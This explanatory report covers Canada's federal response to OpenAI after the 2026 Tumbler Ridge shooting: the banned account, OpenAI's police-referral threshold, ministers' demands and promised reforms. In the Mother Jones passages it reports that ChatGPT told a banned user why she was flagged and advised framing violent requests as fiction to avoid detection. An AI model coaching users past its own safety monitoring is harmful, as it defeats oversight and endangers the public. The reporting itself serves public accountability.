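# Canada's federal response to OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's review

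## What happened at Tumbler Ridge, and what did OpenAI know beforehand?

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town of about 2,400 people in northeastern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old resident, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people there, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then herself. About eight months earlier OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had banned an account of hers over conversations about gun violence. The company did not tell the police about her until after the attack.

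News of the ban came out ten days after the shooting and raised national policy questions about when an AI company should report a user to the police and who should set that rule. Over the following months, federal ministers called OpenAI to Ottawa, obtained promises of change, and asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute (the Institute), a federal body, to review the company's safety procedures. In June 2026 they introduced a bill to regulate social media and AI chatbots.

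Police established the facts of the attack, but the public knows what happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 only from the company's statements, unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and the victims, families and others who are now suing. These accounts agree on the outline but differ on who inside the company wanted to call the police and who decided against it.

### The ban of June 2025

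OpenAI's fullest account is *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026), which Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, sent to the federal AI minister on 26 February 2026. According to O'Leary, an automated system first flagged the account for possibly breaking the company's rules. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had violated the usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral, in which OpenAI tells the police about a user on its own initiative, without a legal order. They found a violation, and OpenAI shut the account down. However, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral. O'Leary did not give the exact date in June or name whoever made the final decision.

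OpenAI had already conceded most of this in its first public statement. It told reporters that it had found the account through "automated tools and human investigations" that look for violent misuse of its models. According to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, it also said it had considered referring the user to police but decided against it. These central facts therefore do not depend on anonymous sources.

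The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) cites unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who said Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days and that the posts alarmed employees. According to these sources, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some read the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders chose not to. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed the ban and said the activity had not met the test for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

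In March, Medicine Hat News (2026) reported on a lawsuit against OpenAI whose plaintiffs allege that "approximately 12 employees" saw an imminent risk in the posts and recommended calling the police, and that leadership "rebuffed" them. The Journal had reported that a dozen people debated the matter and only some wanted to call. Nothing made public so far explains the difference between the two accounts.

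On 2 September thirty more plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal who were at the school, filed complaints in a San Francisco federal court. They newly allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the chats a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One teacher's complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone in his chain of command, with the approval of the chief executive, Sam Altman, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim that is believed but cannot yet be supported from direct knowledge.

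Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations considerations played a role. In his statement as Bond quoted it, Kwon did not say whether the investigators had recommended a call.

The dispute matters for policy because each version points to a different fault. If trained reviewers applied the company's test and the case fell short, the test may have been too strict. If they thought the case met the test and a superior overruled them, a better test would not have helped much, and the company would need to change who decides. The complaints present one side's account, and no court has yet weighed the evidence, so for now they show only that the second version is a real possibility.

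### The second account

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI has a system to catch banned users who come back, but that "despite this detection system" it discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

OpenAI is the only source for this, and O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account, what she used it for, or how it got past the system. The timing O'Leary gave means that OpenAI discovered the account no earlier than 11 February, the day the police released Van Rootselaar's name. According to the company, then, before the attack it knew about one account, had already removed its user, and did not know she was still a customer.

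Police may be able to check this. The B.C. RCMP said in its *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (7 July 2026) that investigators were still collecting data from "multiple social media and online accounts" and analysing seized devices. It also warned against reading anything into its silence, since it was withholding details to protect a possible prosecution.

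### The attack of 10 February 2026

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also polices Tumbler Ridge, gave its main account the next day. According to B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), the local detachment received a report of an active shooter at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time. Officers reached the school within two minutes and soon found the shooter dead, apparently by suicide. She had also killed her mother and half-brother at a house in the town before going to the school.

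The RCMP published the victims' names on 12 February, after consulting the families. B.C. RCMP's *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) lists six people who died at the school: Zoey Benoit, Ticaria Lampert, Abel Mwansa and Kylie Smith, all aged 12; Ezekiel Schofield, 13; and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, 39, who worked there as an education assistant. Jennifer Jacobs, 39, and Emmett Jacobs, 11, died at the house.

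Counts of the wounded vary. Two people, a 12-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman, were airlifted to hospital with serious injuries. The RCMP at first believed one of them had died, and corrected the death toll on 11 February. It also reported about 25 people with "possible injuries", but said medical staff had found no discernible physical injuries among those who went to the local clinic. Press reports of 25 or more injured probably come from that figure.

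On 11 February, Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in British Columbia, said he believed the suspect had acted alone. But eight months later, US authorities charged James Bryant, a man from Washington state, with conspiracy to murder in a foreign country, as The Canadian Press reported in *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

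Local police already knew the household. McDonald told a press conference that there was "a history of police attendance at the family residence" and that some of the calls concerned mental health, DW reported. Police had also temporarily removed guns from the home, according to The Wall Street Journal. This history can support either side of the argument about what a referral in June 2025 might have achieved. A warning from OpenAI would have reached a force that already knew the address, and officers could have compared the chats with what they knew. But the same force had been to the house several times, and the attack still happened. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) reported that the provincial government, when it sued OpenAI in California in September, asserted that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", and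 the known facts support little more than that possibility.

### How the ban became public

OpenAI met with the British Columbia government on 11 February, the day after the attack, in a meeting arranged beforehand. According to the province's account in Global News, the company did not mention that it might hold evidence. The province says OpenAI asked it the next day for a contact at the RCMP, a request that Lethbridge Herald (2026) also reported. The OpenAI staff at the meeting may not have known about the banned account, because police named the shooter on the day of the meeting.

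In a 20 February email reported in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026), Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the shootings, but he did not give a date. This sequence is the only part of OpenAI's account that an outside authority has confirmed.

OpenAI did not, however, tell the public. Roblox, an online gaming platform, had announced on 12 February that it had removed the shooter's account and a simulation of a massacre she had built there. The ChatGPT ban became public eight days later because the Wall Street Journal reported it. Clark found the paper's headline, about employees who "raised alarms", "somewhat misleading" because they had raised them only inside the company and nobody had alerted the police.

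In a statement on 21 February, British Columbia premier David Eby called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and said that police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by digital companies, including AI companies (Government of British Columbia, 2026). The shooter's second ChatGPT account became public on 26 February with O'Leary's letter. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) led with it, though the letter mentions it well down the page, in a promise to improve the detection of repeat offenders.

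### Why two governments had a stake

Canada's constitution gives criminal law to the federal parliament and leaves schools, hospitals and the administration of justice, including most policing, to the provinces. The Tumbler Ridge shooting involved both levels of government. Most of the dead were pupils at a provincial school, and a provincial coroner is to hold an inquest. The RCMP is a federal force, but it does this kind of policing in British Columbia under contract to the province. Any rule for a foreign company with users in every province, though, would most naturally come from the federal government, which was already drafting new laws on privacy and online harms when the story broke.

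Eby wanted the federal government to set a threshold at which AI companies must report a user to the police. He argued that this would help the companies too, because a firm that hands over a user's conversations on its own judgment exposes itself to privacy complaints. CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* quotes him as saying that, under a legal duty, "They're just following the law."

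The matter involved four federal ministers. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, took the lead and became the public face of the government's response. O'Leary addressed her letter to him and copied the other three. Gary Anandasangaree, the Minister of Public Safety, answers in parliament for the RCMP. Sean Fraser, the Minister of Justice and Attorney General, is responsible for criminal law. Marc Miller holds the culture portfolio, which includes online safety, so a law on harmful content would fall to him.

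The AI minister was the first to act. On 23 February, three days after the Journal's report, he summoned OpenAI's safety team to a meeting in Ottawa the next day, which the other three ministers also attended. *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026) reported that he wanted the company to explain its safety protocols and its threshold for passing a potential threat to the police. The government had not yet decided whether its planned laws would cover chatbots.

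## How did OpenAI decide when to call the police, and what did it change?

OpenAI itself had set the procedure that Solomon wanted explained. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* noted that Canada's privacy law does not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. The company therefore set its own referral threshold, the level of apparent danger at which it tells the police about a user, and could change it at any time.

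### From flag to referral

The fullest description of the process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, two months after the Ottawa meeting. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material). They then flag accounts or conversations with possible violations.

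A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation, and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case up for closer review. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software may detect a worrying signal without determining what the user intends. A novelist could write the same sentence about a shooting as someone planning an attack.

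If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account at once. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, and the user can appeal. Most cases, including most bans for violence, end there, and nobody outside the company hears about them.

OpenAI decides whether to refer a user to the police separately from whether to ban them. Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply and rate the risk using "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI can be sure enough that a user broke its rules to ban them and still decide against calling the police, because a referral depends on a guess about what the user will do next.

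OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's account, put it through human review and banned it, but did not refer the case to police. It is less clear how closely anyone examined the case before that decision. O'Leary described a single human review that covered both the ban and the referral, and she did not mention a deeper investigation. OpenAI published its April description after revising the procedure, so the deeper investigation stage may have been different in June 2025, or may not have existed. If the complaints filed in September are right that an investigations team assessed the chats, the case did reach that stage.

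### The old threshold

OpenAI has described its old threshold for calling the police in several ways. In her letter, O'Leary called it "credible and imminent planning". The company's spokeswoman had told the Wall Street Journal that it was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The wording published closest in time to the ban is in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted on 26 August, where the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It added that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

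A test of planning is narrower than a test of risk, because a person can be dangerous without having typed out a plan. If reviewers were looking for planning, several days of gun-violence scenarios could have failed the test simply because the user named no school or date. A test of risk would have given reviewers more discretion. OpenAI has not released the instructions its reviewers used, so outsiders cannot tell which test they applied. The word "may" in the August post also left the company free not to call the police even when a case met the test.

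The word "imminent" is a harder problem, and it appears in every version of the threshold. The attack came about eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within hours or days, a reviewer who judged in June 2025 that no attack was imminent may well have been correct, and the threshold would still have failed. Such a test works much better for a user who threatens to shoot someone tonight than for one who moves towards violence over many months.

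### What O'Leary told the minister

O'Leary wrote to Solomon two days after he and three other ministers pressed OpenAI for changes at a meeting. Her letter listed changes that she said the company had already made and others that it promised to make.

The main change OpenAI had already made was to its referral criteria. It had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to make them "more flexible". Reviewers could now find a potential risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary did not say the old criteria required all three, but the change would make little sense unless missing details had counted heavily against a referral.

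She also wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases. She did not say who they were, how many cases they saw, or whether an executive could overrule them. The last omission matters because executives allegedly overruled OpenAI's own investigators in June 2025.

OpenAI promised to do more work on the criteria with the Canadian government and experts, including on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". At the ministers' request, it would also set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. The company had asked British Columbia for an RCMP contact two days after the shooting, which suggests that it did not already have a suitable one. A direct contact saves time once OpenAI has decided to make a referral, but it would have made no difference in June 2025, when the company decided against making one.

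OpenAI also promised to get better at catching banned users who return, with priority for "the highest risk offenders". Van Rootselaar's second account got past a system that OpenAI already had for this. If the system had caught it, reviewers would have had a second chance to consider her case. O'Leary did not say what the company would do differently.

OpenAI also committed to "periodically assessing" the thresholds in its automated detection. These determine which conversations a human reviewer sees, and are separate from the threshold for referral to police. Loosening the referral criteria doesn't help with a conversation the software never flags. O'Leary also promised that ChatGPT would direct users in distress to helplines in their own country or region, and offered to help develop best practices for the whole industry.

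None of the promises had a deadline or a measure the government could use to check whether OpenAI had kept it. Global News reported that Eby called the changes "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge" and said the case showed why AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when there are no apparent consequences for missing them. His objection would hold even if the new criteria were excellent, because OpenAI could tighten them again next year without telling anyone.

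### When did the criteria change?

The only timing O'Leary gave was "several months ago", which strictly applies to the work with outside experts. She did not say when reviewers started using the more flexible criteria. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect, after similar questions the day before went unanswered.

The new criteria probably date from the autumn or early winter of 2025. O'Leary wrote the letter 16 days after the attack, so "several months ago" puts at least the start of the work before 10 February. The August 2025 post doesn't mention flexible criteria or experts helping to assess threats to other people, which makes a change after August more likely, although such a short public summary could have left these out. This estimate relies on the company's word, and OpenAI has not published a dated version of the criteria that would settle it.

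An early date could also count against OpenAI. If the new criteria were in use before the attack, the company had some time to review accounts it had already banned for violence for any that now called for a referral. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had done so. Her assurance concerned an account "discovered today", and OpenAI had discovered this one in June. If the looser threshold applied only to new flags, OpenAI would not have revisited its old decisions.

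### Would OpenAI refer the account today?

O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI "would refer" the account banned in June 2025 if it were discovered now. News coverage led with this assurance. To test it, an outsider would need to read the chats and know how reviewers apply the criteria. Ideally, the outsider would also see what reviewers who had never heard of Tumbler Ridge decided when given the case.

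Nobody outside the company could do this in February. OpenAI had not shared the conversations, including ChatGPT's replies, with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The RCMP was better placed because OpenAI had contacted its investigators after the attack, but police were collecting evidence about a killing and had not said whether the company's new criteria worked.

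The claim is still plausible. The new criteria address the gap that OpenAI says stopped the referral, and some employees reportedly wanted to call the police even under the old ones. But the people who made the claim already knew that the user had killed eight people, and with that knowledge almost any conversation about guns reads like a warning. A reviewer in 2025 would have seen the same conversation among many others from people who never hurt anyone. The April wording also still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, which leaves a good deal to judgment. The claim would have been easier to defend with "might well refer" in place of "would".

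British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's information and privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting. By the end of October, OpenAI was contesting that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

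Some of the content may already have reached the press. In September, the American magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If the report is accurate, the chats contained more than violent stories, and the decision not to refer the case to police is harder to defend, even under the old threshold.

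In early December a California judge ordered that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be made public in the lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the province, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Once they are published, anyone will be able to compare them with the threshold OpenAI has described, but fully testing O'Leary's claim would still require the unpublished criteria.

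### Referrals and police requests

OpenAI also gives user data to the police when they request it. This differs from a referral, in which the company contacts the police first. To make a request, the police must already suspect someone, or at least know that an account may hold evidence.

OpenAI's policy on requests for user data, in force since 1 January 2026, requires US authorities to have a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent to get basic details about a user, and a warrant or equivalent to get the content of conversations (OpenAI, 2026). The American company serves Canadian users, because OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves only the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The American company may accept a foreign legal order if the order would bind a company in the country that issued it, and if complying is consistent with US law and human rights norms. Otherwise, Canadian police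 have to go through a treaty or another government-to-government channel, so that the request arrives as US legal process.

In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a legal order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. The officer who asks must describe the emergency, specify the data, and explain why there is no time to get an order. OpenAI normally tells users about a government demand before handing over their data, though it can withhold notice if the law forbids it or if someone could be endangered. If the authorities ask, it will preserve data for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. It warns that it may not keep the records without such a request.

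None of this could have replaced a referral in June 2025. The RCMP knew the family's address, but nothing made public suggests that it knew about the ChatGPT account, and without that knowledge it could hardly have requested the account's data.

OpenAI publishes figures on requests every six months. The first column below comes from its report for the second half of 2025, and the second from its *Trust & transparency* page.

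| Requests received | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content (such as name, email address, payment details) | 224 | 620 |
| Content (such as what users typed and what ChatGPT replied) | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

Requests for basic user details nearly tripled from one half-year to the next, and requests for content nearly doubled. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only 1 of the 10 emergency requests. It did not explain the low rate for emergency requests, which could reflect caution, incomplete requests or accounts that did not exist.

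The table does not include referrals. OpenAI does count one other kind of report that it makes without being asked. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for material showing child sexual abuse. The company can therefore publish such numbers, but by the middle of 2026 it had not done so for violence.

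### The first figure on referrals

That changed on 30 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September, or a little more than two a day worldwide. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest, or how many it had made in any earlier quarter. The Canadian share is therefore unknown, and nobody can tell whether the new criteria led to more referrals.

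OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports as support. One concerned a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. He was therefore detained from about 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter that OpenAI was counting. The case still shows that a referral can reach police outside the United States and lead to an arrest. The information had to pass through the FBI and Brazil's justice ministry, and a direct contact with Canadian police could shorten that route for cases in Canada.

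The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Police who see only half of a conversation, in Canada as elsewhere, may struggle to tell whether a user was pushing towards violence or following the chatbot's lead.

In the same announcement, OpenAI added steps that come before any referral. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence, even when it does not notify the police.

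OpenAI also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI will choose what goes into the reports, and has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo found no commitment to break down referrals by country, so the reports may not show how many users OpenAI has reported to police in Canada.

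## What did Solomon ask of Sam Altman in March, and what was delivered?

On 24 February, Evan Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI staff in Ottawa and complained afterwards that they had heard no new proposals. On 4 March, Solomon spoke by video with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and announced that Altman had agreed to a list of actions. By December 2026, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in several ways and published its first figure on referrals, but there was little public evidence that it had completed most of the actions on Solomon's list.

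### The meeting of 24 February

Solomon summoned OpenAI on Monday 23 February, and the meeting took place the next evening. The clearest record of who attended for the government is O'Leary's thank-you letter, written two days later, which named the four ministers and Taleeb Noormohamed, a parliamentary secretary (a member of parliament who assists a minister). Accounts of who represented OpenAI are vaguer. *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (Taylor, 2026) mentioned members of the safety team, while *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (Bloomberg, 2026) referred to senior leaders. Neither article placed Altman at the meeting.

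The ministers had expected OpenAI to explain its safety protocols and bring "concrete solutions." Solomon told reporters the next morning that the company had not offered any concrete proposals. "Of course a failure occurred here," he said, but he would not discuss details of the case.

His complaint is a little hard to reconcile with O'Leary's letter, in which she wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria months earlier. Neither side has said whether the company's staff did not mention the revision on 24 February, or mentioned it and the ministers did not count it as a new proposal.

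Fraser, the justice minister, said the ministers had told OpenAI to make changes, and warned that "if they're not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes." He did not mention a bill or set a date. Boynton (2026) reported in *Minister 'disappointed' in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* that Solomon was also giving the company a chance to set out concrete actions before the government turned to legislation. Fraser's threat was probably not yet a settled plan, since Prime Minister Mark Carney said the same day that the ministers who attended had not briefed him.

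O'Leary's letter arrived on 26 February. Solomon's office told reporters that it was reviewing the letter and would comment in the coming days (The Star, *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*, 2026). By the next day, Solomon had decided to raise the matter with Altman. He also planned to meet other AI companies operating in Canada so that they would all take a "consistent and clear approach" to alerting the police (Osman, *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols*, 2026).

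Solomon's "disappointed" comment was about the February meeting. Bloomberg published it at 3:20 a.m. UTC on 25 February, Tuesday night in Ottawa and eight days before he spoke to Altman. The two occasions are easy to confuse. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) covers the March call but has the February video about the "disappointed" minister embedded halfway down. After the March call, Solomon presented the outcome as progress.

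### The call of 4 March

BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that the two men spoke by video call on the afternoon of Wednesday, 4 March, though most reports call the conversation a meeting. Solomon and Altman are the only named participants. Solomon said he wanted more clarity about the promises in O'Leary's letter and to see them "translated into concrete action".

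Solomon then issued a written statement. Trent Ernst, who publishes the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines, quoted much of it. According to Ernst, in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, it contained six items:

- OpenAI would set up a direct point of contact with the RCMP.
- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to local support services.
- OpenAI would apply its new standards to previously flagged cases, and promptly report to the RCMP any that it should have referred.
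- OpenAI would look into how Canadians with expertise in privacy, mental health and policing could help it find and review high-risk cases in Canada.
- OpenAI would provide a full report on the new systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders and repeat policy violators.
- Solomon would ask the Institute to examine OpenAI's "model" and give his office technical advice.

These commitments differ in strength. Solomon said that Altman had agreed to the police contact and the local services, and that the review of old cases was already under way. OpenAI agreed only to assess how it would include Canadian experts, so it could keep its word without ever bringing any in. The last item was a request to a federal body and did not need Altman's agreement, although the Institute could examine little without the company's help. The statement as Ernst reported it contained no deadlines.

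Solomon seems to have described the item on experts more strongly in a television interview the same day. CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports him saying that Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into OpenAI's safety office to help evaluate future threats. An expert inside that office could see real cases and argue for a referral. The written statement is the safer guide to what OpenAI had agreed to, because ministers and their staff usually choose the wording of such statements with care and nothing OpenAI has said publicly supports the stronger version.

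### Which items did OpenAI confirm?

An OpenAI spokesperson told BetaKit by email that Altman and Solomon had used the call to discuss the company's steps, including stronger referral criteria and better handling of "country and community context". BetaKit noted that the spokesperson did not specifically confirm that OpenAI would apply the new standards retroactively. OpenAI sent Ernst only a sentence saying it remained committed to its work with the Canadian government.

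BetaKit singled out the old cases, but two other requests are also unconfirmed. The reported replies don't mention a report to Ottawa or Canadian experts reviewing individual cases. In her letter, O'Leary promised better detection of repeat violators, but no report about it. She also offered to work with the Canadian government and experts on the referral criteria, but didn't offer them a role in deciding what to do about a particular user.

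BetaKit also judged that Altman's commitments "closely mirror" those in O'Leary's letter. This is true of the police contact and the local services, which she had already promised. The commitments on old cases, the report and the experts' role in individual cases were new. They are also the three that OpenAI did not confirm in public, and the ones that would have given people outside the company the most to check.

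| What Solomon announced | Did OpenAI itself confirm it? | Public evidence of delivery by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with the RCMP | Yes, in O'Leary's letter, as contacts with "Canadian law enforcement authorities" | No announcement that the contact is in place |
| Local support services for users in distress | Yes, in O'Leary's letter | No published check of what Canadian users see |
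| Report on systems to find high-risk offenders and repeat violators | It confirmed work on detection, but not the report | No published report; OpenAI says it has improved detection |
| Review of previously flagged cases | No | Only Solomon's word, in March, that it was under way; no number of cases |
| Canadian experts in high-risk cases | No; it offered only to work with experts on the criteria | No named expert or announced role |
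| Examination by the Institute | Not a promise for OpenAI to make | Solomon said in April that it had begun |

OpenAI may have acted even where a cell in the last column is empty. A police contact could be a phone number and an email address that both sides have good reason to keep private, and OpenAI could have given Solomon a confidential report. But the government announced these commitments to reassure the public, and the public cannot confirm that OpenAI kept them.

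The promise about local support services would be the easiest to check. Without any access to OpenAI's internal systems, anyone in Canada could open ChatGPT, describe a crisis and see whether it suggests a Canadian helpline. The test would need many conversations from different provinces, because the model's answers vary and O'Leary limited the promise to cases where the user's location is known.

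### The review of old cases

The review of old cases could have had the most immediate effect, because it might have found other people whom OpenAI had banned or flagged but never reported. Its scope is uncertain. Solomon's statement covered "previously flagged cases" without a time limit, but Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that he wanted OpenAI to recheck every message flagged in the past year. A review of the year before the call would start in March 2025 and include the account that OpenAI banned that June.

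The two descriptions could mean very different amounts of work. Rechecking every flagged message would mean reopening the flags that reviewers had dismissed. Rechecking only the accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence would take far less work and would probably catch most of the worrying cases, but it would miss anyone a reviewer had wrongly cleared. OpenAI has not said which it did, and it declined to comment to Osman on the request.

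OpenAI's revised criteria also still require an imminent risk, which is hard to apply to old conversations. A reviewer in March 2026 who opened a chat from the previous summer could ask whether the danger had looked imminent when the user wrote it, or whether it was imminent now. Almost every old case would fail the second test, since whatever the user had threatened to do had either happened or not. Solomon's wording points to the first test, because he wanted to find incidents that OpenAI "would have" referred under the new standards. The RCMP would then receive reports about dangers that had seemed imminent many months before, and officers would have to work out whether any danger remained.

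Some people reported in this way would be harmless. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI has said that it avoids referring too many users partly because unannounced police visits can be distressing. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit before the call that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chats could harm privacy. He compared them to requiring Google to monitor and report on people's emails. The Canadian technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike email, are built to be agreeable and persuasive. Her point is a good reason to monitor what the chatbot does, but it doesn't resolve Geist's worry about the people whose words end up with the police. That worry is stronger for a retroactive review, which covers people who wrote when OpenAI had a stricter test for calling the police.

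Solomon did not say how many old cases OpenAI had reopened or how many it had sent to the RCMP, and no figure appears to have come out since. Neither number can be worked out from the "over 200" referrals OpenAI announced in October, because that figure covers a period that began almost four months after the call and does not separate old cases from new ones. Besides the arrest in Brazil, the only example OpenAI linked to was a cyberstalking case in Florida, according to Rijo.

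A count of the cases found in the review would have been useful and would not have identified anyone. If the review had found dozens of Canadian cases, OpenAI had regularly missed people under the old threshold. If it had found none apart from Van Rootselaar's, the looser criteria might not be much looser in practice, and O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer that account would be more doubtful. The review could have found no other cases, so the lack of a number does not show that OpenAI skipped it.

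### The report on repeat violators

Of the three new items, the report bears most directly on what went wrong at Tumbler Ridge, because Van Rootselaar had got back onto ChatGPT with a second account after her ban. The Mother Jones investigation in September clarified what such a report would have to explain. Mark Follman, who wrote it after reading large parts of her chat history, found that she had used the second account to tell ChatGPT what happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her messages, and advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reported that Follman had asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The company declined to answer any of his questions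 about the investigation.

Follman's findings suggest two weaknesses. OpenAI's software did not connect a new account to a banned user, and the chatbot helped that user disguise her requests. Better account matching would address the first weakness, but it would not stop a first-time user from disguising requests the same way. A report limited to repeat violators could therefore be accurate and still omit the second weakness.

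Vennavally-Rao noted that OpenAI has said it improved its detection of repeat violators, but the company gave no figures. It would be useful to know what share of banned users open another account and how long OpenAI takes to find them. OpenAI cannot count the returning users it never notices, but it could estimate their number by testing how often staff can get back in under new names.

Solomon may have received a report privately. In September, the government said the Mother Jones findings raised "serious questions", which is weak evidence that he had not received one, or that it did not cover the second account. But a minister who already knew the answers might have said the same in public, particularly during a police investigation.

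OpenAI has promised a separate Community Safety Report for early 2027, about violence prevention and how well the company's safeguards work. It could include the information Solomon wanted about repeat violators, but OpenAI has not committed to that.

### Changes that were not on the list

Several of OpenAI's changes since March address problems in the Tumbler Ridge case, but Solomon requested none of them. On 30 October the company announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators. Constantin reported that ChatGPT would no longer reconstruct an attack or compare in detail the harm different attacks caused, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Follman found that Van Rootselaar's last exchanges with ChatGPT, on the day of the shooting, were about the timing of earlier school shootings, so the new limit could affect conversations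 like hers.

It is also easier to check than anything on Solomon's list except the local support services, since researchers can ask ChatGPT about past attacks and read the answers. OpenAI said the new limits would begin to roll out within weeks. They restrict what the chatbot tells users but don't settle who decides whether to tell the police, the question that had brought the company to Ottawa.

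Solomon asked for Canadian experts to take part. According to Rijo, OpenAI wrote in October that it continued to rely on mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases. O'Leary had written much the same in February, before Solomon's request. OpenAI did not say that any of the experts were Canadian.

### Altman's apology

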